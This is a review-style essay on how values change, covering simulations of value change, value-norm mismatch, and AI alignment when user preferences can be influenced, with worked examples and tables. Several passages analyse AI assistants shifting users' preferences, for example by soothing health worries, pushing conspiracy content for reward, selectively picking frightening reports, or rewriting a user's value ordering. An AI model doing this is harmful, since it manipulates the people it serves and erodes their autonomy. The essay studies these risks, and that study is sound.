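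| Someone invents an alternative | safety, reliability, sustainability | wind | noise and spoiled landscapes |

The noise and the spoiled views may then cause values to change again. A society that had valued sustainability from the start would have recognised the pollution earlier, while it was less severe.

The simulation is simpler than the example and has no named values such as safety or sustainability. Each simulated value has an importance and a fixed set of problems that it helps agents recognise. Dynamism is therefore a temporary rise in importance, adaptation is a lasting rise, and emergence is a rise from zero. The model does not include Jane's kind of change, in which fairness stays equally important but its meaning changes.

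### What happened in 7,168 runs

The model has six main inputs. Three are the probabilities of choosing each response to a problem. The others are value memory, the size of sudden changes in the society's needs, and "openness to change", which sets how fast values change and how likely agents are to find new technologies. De Wildt and van de Poel used a standard sampling scheme to choose combinations of inputs, for a total of 512 × (2 × 6 + 2) = 7,168 runs. They then used a search procedure to find the ranges of inputs that led to particular outcomes.

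Societies with short memories for values coped badly. When value memory was below about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, agents mostly discovered problems only once the problems were severe. Above 20, agents often recognised problems through values they already had, and the total severity of problems was lower. De Wildt and van de Poel take this as a reason why real societies have fairly stable values, even if values are only tools.

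The worst outcomes mostly occurred in runs with large shocks and little openness. Here a shock is a sudden change in needs, as when a drought increases the need for food. Total severity over a run averaged about 600,000. The runs above 850,000 mostly had shocks between 2.3 and 4, the maximum, and openness between 0 and 31 out of 100. More open societies had fewer perceived problems at any given time, but they had more unperceived ones and created more new problems. Overall, openness reduced total severity only a little.

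These results don't show how much the societies gained by changing their values. The openness setting controls innovation as well as value change, so a closed society might do badly only because it invents too little. Running the model with a separate setting for each would show whether a society with fixed values and plenty of inventions copes as well as one whose values change.

De Wildt and van de Poel count a large change in the importance of values within a short time as a moral revolution. The number of moral problems averaged 7,242 before revolutions, about 1.3 times the overall average of 5,549. The paper's picture of the model shows only five problems, so these numbers are presumably totals over many agents or steps, and their ratio is more informative than either number. Revolutions were more frequent after stronger shocks and in societies with few values, often only two.

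Some of these results follow almost directly from the model's rules. Agents raise the importance of values in response to problems, so more problems should lead to larger changes in values. Agents without the relevant value can't notice a problem early, so forgetting values is bound to delay discovery. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a result comes from the pragmatist account or from other choices they made in building the model. They added the stability of values to the list of things the model should reproduce after realising that values could vanish from it altogether, which seemed undesirable. Reproducing that stability is therefore a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

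The model did produce a surprise about lock-in, which de Wildt and van de Poel define as the continued use of a technology that the society considers unacceptable. They expected lock-in to result from value change combined with little innovation. Instead they found three patterns:

| Lock-ins | Innovation | Temporary value change | Lasting value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few short ones | high | high | low |
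| Several larger ones | high | low | high |
| Many short ones | low | high | low |

They conclude that the runs neither confirm nor refute their hypothesis. Their explanation is that a temporary change in values gets a society out of lock-in for a short time, but the lock-in returns with the old values unless somebody has invented something better in the meantime. After a lasting change, suitable inventions may take a long time to appear.

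The rules also allow lock-in to end because people stop objecting. If sustainability becomes important for only a year, coal is unacceptable for that year and then no longer counts as locked in, even though the pollution continues. If technologies are assessed only by the society's current values, a lapse in concern can look like an improvement, so a modeller should also track how severe the problems are.

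The simulation can't produce the best-known kind of lock-in, where people keep using an inferior technology although a better one is available. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted the typewriters it was designed for. The simulation can't produce such cases because its agents always choose an acceptable technology over an unacceptable one if they can. De Wildt and van de Poel point out that a modeller could change this rule without giving up the pragmatist account.

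### One society, one set of values

In this model, values belong to the society, and its agents hardly differ. The model therefore can't represent a country where city dwellers adopt sustainability as a value and miners don't. It also leaves out moral dissenters, who in some theories start moral revolutions by pointing out problems the old morality can't handle. De Wildt and van de Poel use the number and severity of problems as a rough substitute for dissent. The code is public in CoMSES, an online library of simulations, under the title *Modelling value change*, so anyone can try to add such differences.

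De Wildt and van de Poel also didn't compare their results with real data, so they draw no conclusion about whether societies work this way. Suitable data would be hard to choose because, as van de Poel and co-authors note in a chapter on news coverage of COVID-19, earlier publications disagree about how the pandemic affected values. One expected more emphasis on security, another found no value change, and a third saw more emphasis on non-material values. A modeller could match any of these claims by adjusting the probabilities of temporary and lasting change.

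Despite these gaps, de Wildt and van de Poel see their model as having an advantage over models that use Schwartz's theory. Those models can show how values affect the choice of technology, but they can't represent a new value that arises from a technology's side effects, because the theory's list of values is fixed. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge in a note that Schwartz's theory arguably has much better empirical support. Melnyk and colleagues say this support is why the theory is popular among modellers, and add that philosophical accounts are often too abstract to relate easily to observations.

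The two approaches make different predictions about the coal example. If sustainability has to emerge from nothing, people should overlook pollution until it becomes severe. If it is part of universalism, which Schwartz finds in every culture, at least some people should object while pollution is still mild, and more should object as it gets worse. The early concerns about forests and farming that van de Poel and Kudina mention fit the second prediction better. Still, a general concern for nature may not be enough for people to notice a particular problem, such as invisible gases that warm the climate. Historians could compare when people first complained about different kinds of pollution, and in what terms.

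### Recording a community's changing values

A model in which people and communities hold different values needs a way to store them all. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, propose one that can also represent Jane's kind of change. They describe a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram with the general value at the top, more specific interpretations below it, and tests that a computer can check at the bottom. These tests are groundings. Each item in the taxonomy also has a number for its importance, for example from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1, so the same structure holds both what a value means and how much it matters.

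Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. Its first users were a community of single mothers, who understood fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they offer. In a second community, volunteers helped older people, who rarely offered help themselves, so this community understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers.

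Osman and d'Inverno handle the difference by giving each context its own importance numbers for the same taxonomy. In their example, the volunteers' community gives the even-workload test 0.9 and the give-and-take tests 0. The mothers see this interpretation of fairness, like it, and revise what fairness means to them, giving 0.8 to balancing requests against offers and 0.7 to an even workload.

The framework also measures how well behaviour fits a community's values:

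alignment = sum over all tests of (importance × degree to which the behaviour passes the test) / number of tests

Suppose a community passes the give-and-take test to degree 0.5 and the workload test to degree 0.9. If the importance of these tests is 1 and 0.5, its alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. (The printed formula for give and take is upside down, since it gives people higher marks for asking for more help than they offer.)

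This score is a poor guide to change over time. If the members came to care half as much about both tests but behaved exactly as before, alignment would fall to about 0.24, even though their ordering had not changed. Dividing by the sum of the importance numbers instead of the number of tests would solve this problem as long as no importance is negative, because the score would then be 0.63 in both cases.

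Osman and d'Inverno suggest setting a value's importance to the average importance of the items below it in the taxonomy, which creates another difficulty. Suppose the mothers had at first accepted only the give-and-take test, with an importance of 0.8, so that fairness was also at 0.8. Adding the workload test at 0.7 would lower fairness to 0.75. Privacy, if it were at 0.78, would then rank above fairness, even though the mothers had only added a second way of being fair. A modeller can keep changes in grounding separate from changes in ordering by storing the value's importance directly and using the lower numbers only to divide it among those items.

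Osman and d'Inverno write that their model covers how the values of individuals and communities change over time. The structure they define can differ between holders and contexts, but it has no symbol for time and no rule for when an importance number changes or by how much. A modeller could save a dated copy after every community meeting and see which numbers had changed, but couldn't use the framework to predict the next change.

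They also leave open how a community agrees on its taxonomy, suggesting voting, negotiation or a board's decision as possibilities. The choice affects how to interpret a change in the community's values, because if its numbers are an average of its members' numbers, they can shift just because a new family joins. Saving the individual taxonomies alongside the collective one would reveal this.

### When values and norms come apart

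A community's rules can lag behind its values, but they can also shape them. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme on this relationship. It considers organisations of people who have software agents acting for them. It defines such a system as being in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that people can follow both the rules and their own priorities. The equilibrium need not be perfect, since some disobedience can be good for a system, and it won't last, because members come and go and circumstances change.

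Ajmeri and colleagues list six ways in which values, norms and behaviour can come apart:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | A rule makes vaccination compulsory for someone whose values oppose it |
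| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

A mismatch can arise because the facts have changed, even if nobody's values have. When a pandemic ends, for example, a vaccination requirement may become pointless for people who care about health as much as ever. An organisation that measured only the mismatch might conclude that its members no longer cared about health and drop other health rules they still wanted.

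Under the proposal, an organisation can reduce a mismatch by revising its norms, or its members can do so by reflecting on their values. Reflection may change the order of someone's values or the strength of a preference, or make them aware of a preference they already had. Ajmeri and colleagues want both processes. If people never reconsider their values, the organisation may keep rewriting its rules to suit passing demands, or the rules may have to become ever more complicated or rigid.

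### Tipping points in both directions

Ajmeri and colleagues expect some of these changes to be sudden. They define two tipping points. At one, a shift in values forces norms to be revised, for instance because many people stop following a rule. At the other, a norm has become so familiar that it has a lasting effect on what people value. They give no formula for either, but a small example shows how both could arise.

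Suppose ten people decide whether to wear a mask, which fully promotes health (+1) and fully damages freedom (−1). Their weights on health are 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 and so on up to 0.49, and the rest of each person's weight is on freedom. Anyone without a mask also meets disapproval, which costs them 0.4 times the share of people who wear one. By the standard scoring rule, a person wears a mask if

weight on health > 0.5 − 0.2 × share of people wearing masks

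When everybody wears a mask, the limit is 0.3, so all ten continue. If everyone's weight on health falls by 0.005, all ten still wear masks. If it falls by 0.02, the least concerned person's weight drops to 0.29 and that person stops. That raises the limit to 0.32, so the next person, whose weight is now 0.31, stops too, and so on until nobody wears a mask. The organisation must then find another way to enforce the rule or revise it. Restoring the original weights wouldn't make people wear masks again, because the limit is 0.5 when there is no disapproval.

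All ten rank freedom above health before, during and after the collapse, so a model that stored only these rankings could not explain it. Someone who looked only at compliance would not have expected the collapse, because everyone had obeyed the rule even though it went against their main priority. Ajmeri and colleagues make a related point when they call for measures that distinguish people who have internalized a norm from those who fear punishment.

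Suppose the original weights hold, but each month of wearing a mask raises a person's weight on health by 0.01, as in the automatic route to value change that Bardi and Goodwin describe. If the organisation lifts the rule after twelve months, and the disapproval ends with it, six of the ten will continue to wear masks. If it lifts the rule after twenty months, all ten will, and nobody will need to enforce the norm because it has changed their orderings. Whether an organisation may set out to change people's values in this way is a separate question.

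### How fast values and norms adapt

The mask example depends on timing. According to Ajmeri and colleagues, technology and the economy change at one pace, norms at another and people's values at a third. If norms and values lag behind events, the norms no longer serve their purpose and people stop trusting them. But people can't coordinate if norms and values change too quickly, because nobody knows what to expect of anyone else.

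*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains an update rule that makes the cost of lagging behind easier to calculate. Its simulated people have positions on many value dimensions, and each environment has a set of values that would serve them best. Leaving aside the other influences in the model, each person closes a fixed share of the gap to those values at every step. If the environment drifts steadily, the gap settles at

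gap = drift per step / share of the gap closed per step

With the model's usual settings of 0.002 and 0.05, people's values trail the environment by 0.04. After a sudden shift of 0.8, about half the gap would remain after 14 steps and a tenth after 45.

The same calculation can include norms. If an organisation revises its rules at each step to close a fraction 0.02 of the gap between them and its members' values, the rules lag behind those values by a further 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1. Most of the total lag of 0.14 then comes from the rules, so revising them faster would reduce the lag more than getting people to change their values faster.

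The calculation assumes that the best values are those that help people get on in their environment. A dissenter who rejected a cruel but stable social order would therefore count as badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary, so a small gap isn't always a sign of moral health.

In at least one simulation, rules and values both change as countries, the model's agents, update their strategies against COVID-19 (CoMSES, *Relating shared strategies with value prioritization of nations*). In *Examining the Interplay Between National Strategies and Value Change*, Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) found that openness to change was correlated with more relaxed rules but didn't directly lead governments to relax them. The correlation emerged because open governments were more flexible in changing rules in either direction. An organisation that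 looked for tipping points in correlations between values and norms could mistake such a correlation for a direct influence.

Ajmeri and colleagues themselves report no simulation. Their proposal defines the parts of a future model and leaves the working rules to later research:

| Part | What they specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | six types, with examples | how to represent norms and values in a common form and measure the distance between them |
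| Tipping points | one in each direction | where they lie and how to detect that one is near |
| Speed | three timescales | which rates of change are sustainable |
| Norm revision | four stages: diagnosis, candidate rules, deliberation, implementation | the procedure for each stage |
| Value reflection | what it can change | what should trigger it and how to carry it out |

The most delicate gap is whether the agent or its user should do the reflecting. Ajmeri and colleagues want software agents to monitor conflicts between values, norms and behaviour, start a review when conflicts persist, and consult the person "when necessary". Suppose a phone assistant's user ranks privacy first, but their employer requires staff to share their location. If the assistant reviewed the ordering of the user's values by itself, it could end the conflict by ranking safety above privacy. All its measures of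 mismatch would improve, but the user would still object to sharing their location. A designer could prevent this by letting the assistant point out the conflict and suggest a review, while allowing only the user to change the ordering.

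## Advice that changes the values it serves

An assistant that isn't allowed to edit its user's value ordering can still change it by giving advice. Its designer then has to decide which of the user's orderings the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

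The assistant could follow Alice's earlier ordering, her present one, the one she is likely to have in future, or the one she would endorse after careful thought. If its designers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is content with a diet she once asked it to prevent, because reassurance satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat better.

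### How far a conversation shifts priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured how chatbots affect people's value priorities. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether somebody should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants answered 19 items from a Schwartz questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and recommend nothing, and had not named any values in the instructions.

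The main measure was personal focus, the priority of personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) over social values (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale after a chat with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On average, all groups initially gave slightly more priority to the social values, but the three chat groups gave more priority to the personal values after their chats. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08.

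This effect is large compared with the average shifts of up to about 0.2 standard deviations per decade found in the panel surveys described earlier, but it was brief. It looks more like a temporary activation of certain values than a lasting change in their order. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while the uncentred ratings of self-transcendence barely fell. The chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time.

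Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments, and the changes lasted for two weeks. The experiment measured judgments, which can change while value priorities stay the same.

Even if the effect fades, an assistant that estimates its user's weights just after a conversation may record its own influence and treat it as the user's own ordering of values. Measuring before the conversation, or again some time later, would reduce this risk. User satisfaction is a poor indicator of this influence, since participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how much their priorities changed.

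### A model in which the agent can change preferences

Researchers often describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of possible states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything in the person that affects how they judge a step. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has two main rules:

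probability of the next state and next θ = function of (present state, present θ, action)

reward for a step = R<sub>θ</sub>(state, action, next state)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can be good under one θ and bad under another. If no policy is best for every θ the person could reach, the designer has to choose which θ should count.

In the model, an agent influences the person if its policy changes the probabilities of the different sequences of θ from what they would be if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. Neither definition requires an intention to influence anyone.

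θ also includes beliefs and emotions, so it can change while the value ordering stays the same. If a phone assistant's user starts sharing their location, the reason could be new information about crime or a new priority for safety, and the model may represent both in the same way. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in preferences, but they leave it to whatever method learns the reward functions to separate the two.

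### Two steps with Bob and Diana

Suppose an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, and seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his original views. With his original views, Bob values each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. The table applies these numbers, which come from Carroll and colleagues, to two steps. Real-time reward is calculated from the preferences Bob has when each step begins, and final reward is calculated for both steps from the preferences he has at the end.

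| What the assistant does | Original Bob's total | Changed Bob's total | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone twice | 20 | −200 | 20 | 20 |
| Shows him theories twice | −200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Leaves him alone, then shows theories | −90 | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| Shows theories, then leaves him alone | −90 | 0 | −200 | −90 |

The assistant's final reward is 200 for changing Bob and 20 for leaving him alone. Its real-time reward is higher for leaving him alone, but only because there are two steps. Over three steps, the real-time reward for changing him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

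A designer could protect Bob with a rule called ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. The original Bob gives inaction a total of 20 and every other plan a negative total, so the assistant has to leave him alone.

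The same rule can block a useful change. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad about once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana as for Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. The trainer therefore doesn't nudge her under ParetoUD, but gets her to exercise under final reward.

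Most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No general formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The designer has to add information about why one change is acceptable and the other isn't.

### Eight answers to the same problem

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and apply them to the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it without encouragement, and if he does become a poet, he will hate it.

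| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Change Bob and Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at that step | yes, beyond two steps | no |
| Final reward | those the person has at the end | yes | yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | those the person had at the start | no | yes |
| Natural shifts reward | those the person would have had without the agent | no | yes |
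| Constrained real-time reward | those at that step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | no | no |
| Myopic reward | those at that step, with no planning beyond it | no | yes |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer considers correct | depends on the set | depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could reach | no | no |

Under initial reward, the agent gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can still change what the person wants. Serving the original Derek, for example, means making him a poet. Initial reward can also lock preferences in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrived, the assistant would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to change his mind.

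Recommender systems that learn from clicks optimise something like real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective will favour an irreversible change in a person's preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the person's average reward above the best possible without it. The reward after the change is judged by the new preferences. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it could encourage clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

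Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to optimizing final reward. People rate an answer after it has influenced them, so flattery and false confidence can raise its rating. Carroll and colleagues note that these comparisons with existing systems depend on simplifying assumptions.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues had already called this caution the rule's main weakness. They suggested that if no action is clearly good for every version of the person, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

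A different objection is that a rule comparing only outcomes can approve a method that many people would call manipulative. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this plan because every version of Charlie prefers the result to what would happen if the assistant did nothing, even after accounting for the anxiety.

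### Choosing for a self that will change

People face the same problem when they make choices that will change them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines somebody who prefers to remain childless but expects to prefer being a parent if they adopt. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values personally transformative. Paul argues that some are also epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know beforehand what they are like. A person who can't know what parenthood will be like can't assign it a value in the usual way, but can still choose according to whether they want to find out.

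Pettigrew objects that people can treat their future values like any other uncertainty and estimate them from other people's experience. Paul replies that a person who relies on such evidence isn't choosing authentically, from their own point of view. This exchange matters for an assistant because predictions about what a user will come to value depend heavily on data from other people. The data may show that most parents are glad they had children, but can't determine whether a particular user should want to become someone who agrees with them.

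Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). Someone who takes a music course to learn to love classical music doesn't yet value it as they hope to. They act on a reason they only partly understand, and they understand it better as they practise. Callard considers aspiration rational, as a gradual process of learning rather than a single decision, although Carroll and colleagues list her with Paul among philosophers who find no rational basis for decisions that change the self.

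A serious objection is that a cult recruit could describe their progress in the same terms. Callard's account partly answers this, because aspirants do much of the work themselves and can already see where they fall short of the value they are trying to acquire. An assistant could support this work with exercises and criticism. But the recruit may report the same experience, so an outsider would still have to examine how the group produced the change.

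Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that must decide together:

value of an outcome = sum over selves of (weight of the self × value that self gives the outcome)

The weights sum to 1, and the person uses their present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is. Future selves count because the decision affects them. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* adds that past selves may have a claim too if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

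Suppose that only the selves who would exist in an outcome count, and that their scores are comparable. Let w be the weight of the original Bob. With Bob's numbers, showing him theories twice is worth −200w + 200(1 − w) and leaving him alone is worth 20, so the assistant should change him only if w is below 0.45. The formula can treat Bob and Diana differently only if somebody gives the original Bob more weight than the tired Diana.

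*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) makes this point with the case of Fernando, who must decide now whether to commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose his present self values donating at 10 and keeping the money at 4, while his retired self values them at 2 and 9. He should donate if his present self has a weight above 7/13, or about 0.54, but rationality alone doesn't determine the weight.

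Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, so Fernando, who now values charity, should donate. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now but will prefer charity later. By the same principle, she should buy the portraits, though one could argue that her later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. The theory allows either choice. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book, arguing that no decision theory could do much better.

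Similarity is also a weak defence against gradual influence. A user next month will closely resemble the user today, so an assistant that looked only a month ahead could give nearly full weight to each small change it caused. Over ten years, it could lead the user to an ordering of values they would have rejected at the start.

### What the user would approve on reflection

Nudges steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards. As Pettigrew explains it, this is the judgment they would make with all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases.

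Paul and Sunstein found a problem with this test. If the government nudged a person who wanted to stay childless into adopting, the new parent would approve, but only because the nudge had changed their values. Pettigrew argues that simply requiring approval both before and after the nudge also fails. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's eventual proposal still requires approval at both times, but bases it on an overall judgment that gives weight to the person's values at other times.

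The ideal conditions also depend on an unstated choice about what counts as good reasoning. Pettigrew considers somebody who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but refuses because they care much less about their life after retirement than about the present. If that attitude is irrational, the ideal version of the person lacks it and approves of a nudge towards £200, but if it is merely unusual, the ideal version keeps it and objects. An assistant that follows the value ordering its user would endorse on reflection therefore also relies on its designer's theory of what good reflection is.

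### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how preferences change instead of picking one ordering to serve. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model separates beliefs from preferences, and the assistant's actions from how it presents information. The assistant tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints, which could apply to Alice as follows.

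| Constraint | What it would require for Alice |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The assistant doesn't deepen the conflict between her cravings and her wish to be healthy |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she doesn't regret how things went |
| Bounded influence | Her priorities don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Her beliefs about her health don't become less accurate |
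| Empowerment under uncertainty | If her wishes are unclear, the assistant keeps her options open |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward: if the assistant has soothed Alice into unhealthy eating, she may not regret it. The other constraints have to rule out such cases. Epistemic integrity would do this if the assistant had made her underestimate the risks, but not if it had only drawn her attention away from them.

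Bounded influence could catch the second case, but the proposed measure can miss influence because it compares only the person's average expected preferences under the assistant with those under the baseline. Suppose a user's weight on safety would stay at 0.5 without the assistant, but the assistant's advice moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though the user's weight is certain to change. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do, would reveal the influence.

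Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor, since teaching is supposed to change people. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They don't specify how large a change should be permitted. The timing of a check would matter too. With a limit of 0.3 points, all three chatbots in the chatbot experiment would fail a check made just after the conversation and pass one made after the next dilemma.

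### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

These proposals suggest that three kinds of influence can be separated by what changes, how the assistant causes the change, and whether the user would accept the method if they knew all about it.

| | Learning | Persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | beliefs or understanding, and sometimes the ordering as a result | the ordering | beliefs, the ordering or both |
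| Method | accurate and balanced information | open argument that the user can examine and reject | falsehood, slanted selection, or pressure that bypasses the user's judgment |
| Would the informed user accept the method? | yes, before and after | yes, before and after | no, at least before |

Suppose a phone assistant tells its user how many robberies there were nearby last year, and the user decides to share their location. The user has learned something, but may still give safety and privacy the same weights as before. If the assistant instead argues openly that the family's peace of mind deserves more weight, and the user agrees, it has persuaded them. If it picks out frightening crime reports because users who share their location give it better ratings, it is manipulating the user, even if every report is true.

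The last criterion concerns the method because people can reasonably object to a result in advance and still accept the method that produces it. Diana may not want to exercise today but may have chosen a trainer that argues with her. Charlie might welcome drinking more water and still object to an assistant that frightened him into it. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which AI influence worked despite warnings or disclosure, so the fact that informed people still change their minds doesn't show that they approve of the method.

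The shift towards personal focus in the chatbot experiment doesn't fit any column well. Nobody had told the chatbots to change people's values, and the chatbots didn't openly argue for a change. Participants learned only afterwards that the study concerned their value priorities. Accidental influence like this should be disclosed and measured repeatedly, even when nobody has manipulated anyone.

The criteria also help with Alice's request for fast food. If her doctor has told her the health problem is gone, she has learned something that removes the reason for her earlier instruction, and the assistant should follow her present wishes. If the assistant has spent weeks playing down the risks, it has helped produce her new ordering and can't use that ordering as authority to drop the instruction. If she just wants a burger, the assistant could remind her what she asked for and why, then let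 her decide. That would favour her present ordering, which is easier to defend for one meal than for a choice she can't reverse. It would also weaken the instruction, since Alice gave it because she expected to change her mind.

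## Language-model agents whose value priorities shift

Observing how ten years of advice affects a person's values would take ten years, so researchers increasingly simulate people with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These agents can read a situation described in ordinary language and respond in ways that nobody programmed. But researchers don't set how much weight the agents give each value, so when the agents' choices change, it is hard to tell why.

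### How a language model gets its values

The simplest method is to describe the values in the prompt. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each value in two or three sentences. One of its prompts begins "You value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes."

Other researchers start from survey answers. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use 14 "expert" agents to interpret a real person's answers to the World Values Survey and write a coherent profile. They report 90.78 per cent fidelity in restoring the values of 480 people from 12 countries. A third method is to write a life story. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) give each simulated employee a portrait and a narrative of each working day.

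A researcher can also train the values into the model. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that small models trained on ethical dilemmas learned stable priorities, while larger models that only received instructions remained brittle.

With any of these methods, a modeller has to measure the agent's value ordering. The earlier models store weights that a modeller can look up, but a prompt about power doesn't specify how much power matters compared with security or tradition. That depends on what the language model learned in training and on the rest of the prompt.

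Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their agents a Schwartz questionnaire. Without a value prompt, GPT-4o scored 5.48 for benevolence and 3.19 for power on a scale from 1 to 6. The prompt favouring power raised its power score to 5.97, and a prompt rejecting power lowered it to 1.11. Both prompts are extreme, and the shifts they produced are several times larger than any average change in the Dutch panel.

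Prompting gave much less control over the other values. Zhang and colleagues checked whether related values moved in the direction that Schwartz's circle predicts, and got consistency scores of 0.47 to 0.51 out of 1. Values that rose or fell at random would score about 0.5, though the researchers call their scores high. A modeller who prompts an agent to care more about power can't assume that its concern for universalism will fall, as it tends to in people.

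### Dilemmas that escalate over five steps

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, measured the priorities models already had instead of giving them values. They used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas, each escalating over five steps. In the paper's main example, you find a wallet full of cash when you badly need money. A stranger demands it. Then somebody begs for it to pay for a child's medical treatment, but the name on the ID card doesn't match. That person threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to hand the wallet over.

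Each step offers two actions. Three models labelled each action with one of six moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (purity) and liberty. Human judges agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels they checked. The researchers then tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B, Mistral Small, Qwen-Plus, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Plus. From the second step on, they gave each model the earlier steps and the choices it had made in them.

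For most models, the overall ranking of values stayed the same: care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. The strength of the preferences changed more. The table shows some of the larger changes, measured by how often a model chose a value when it was one of the options.

| Model | Value | Step 1 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | fairness | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | liberty | 27% | 34% |
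| GLM-4-Air | loyalty | 27% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | sanctity | 52% | 42% |

These shares can change even if the model's priorities don't, because they depend on which value is on the other side. On average, the models chose fairness over loyalty 83 per cent of the time, but over care only 48 per cent. If fairness were paired with care in nine out of ten dilemmas at step 1 and with loyalty in the tenth, its share would be 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 83 = 51.5 per cent. If it were paired with each equally often at step 5, its share would be 65.5 per cent. That 14-point rise is nearly as large as Gemini's change, even though the model would treat each pair the same way at both steps.

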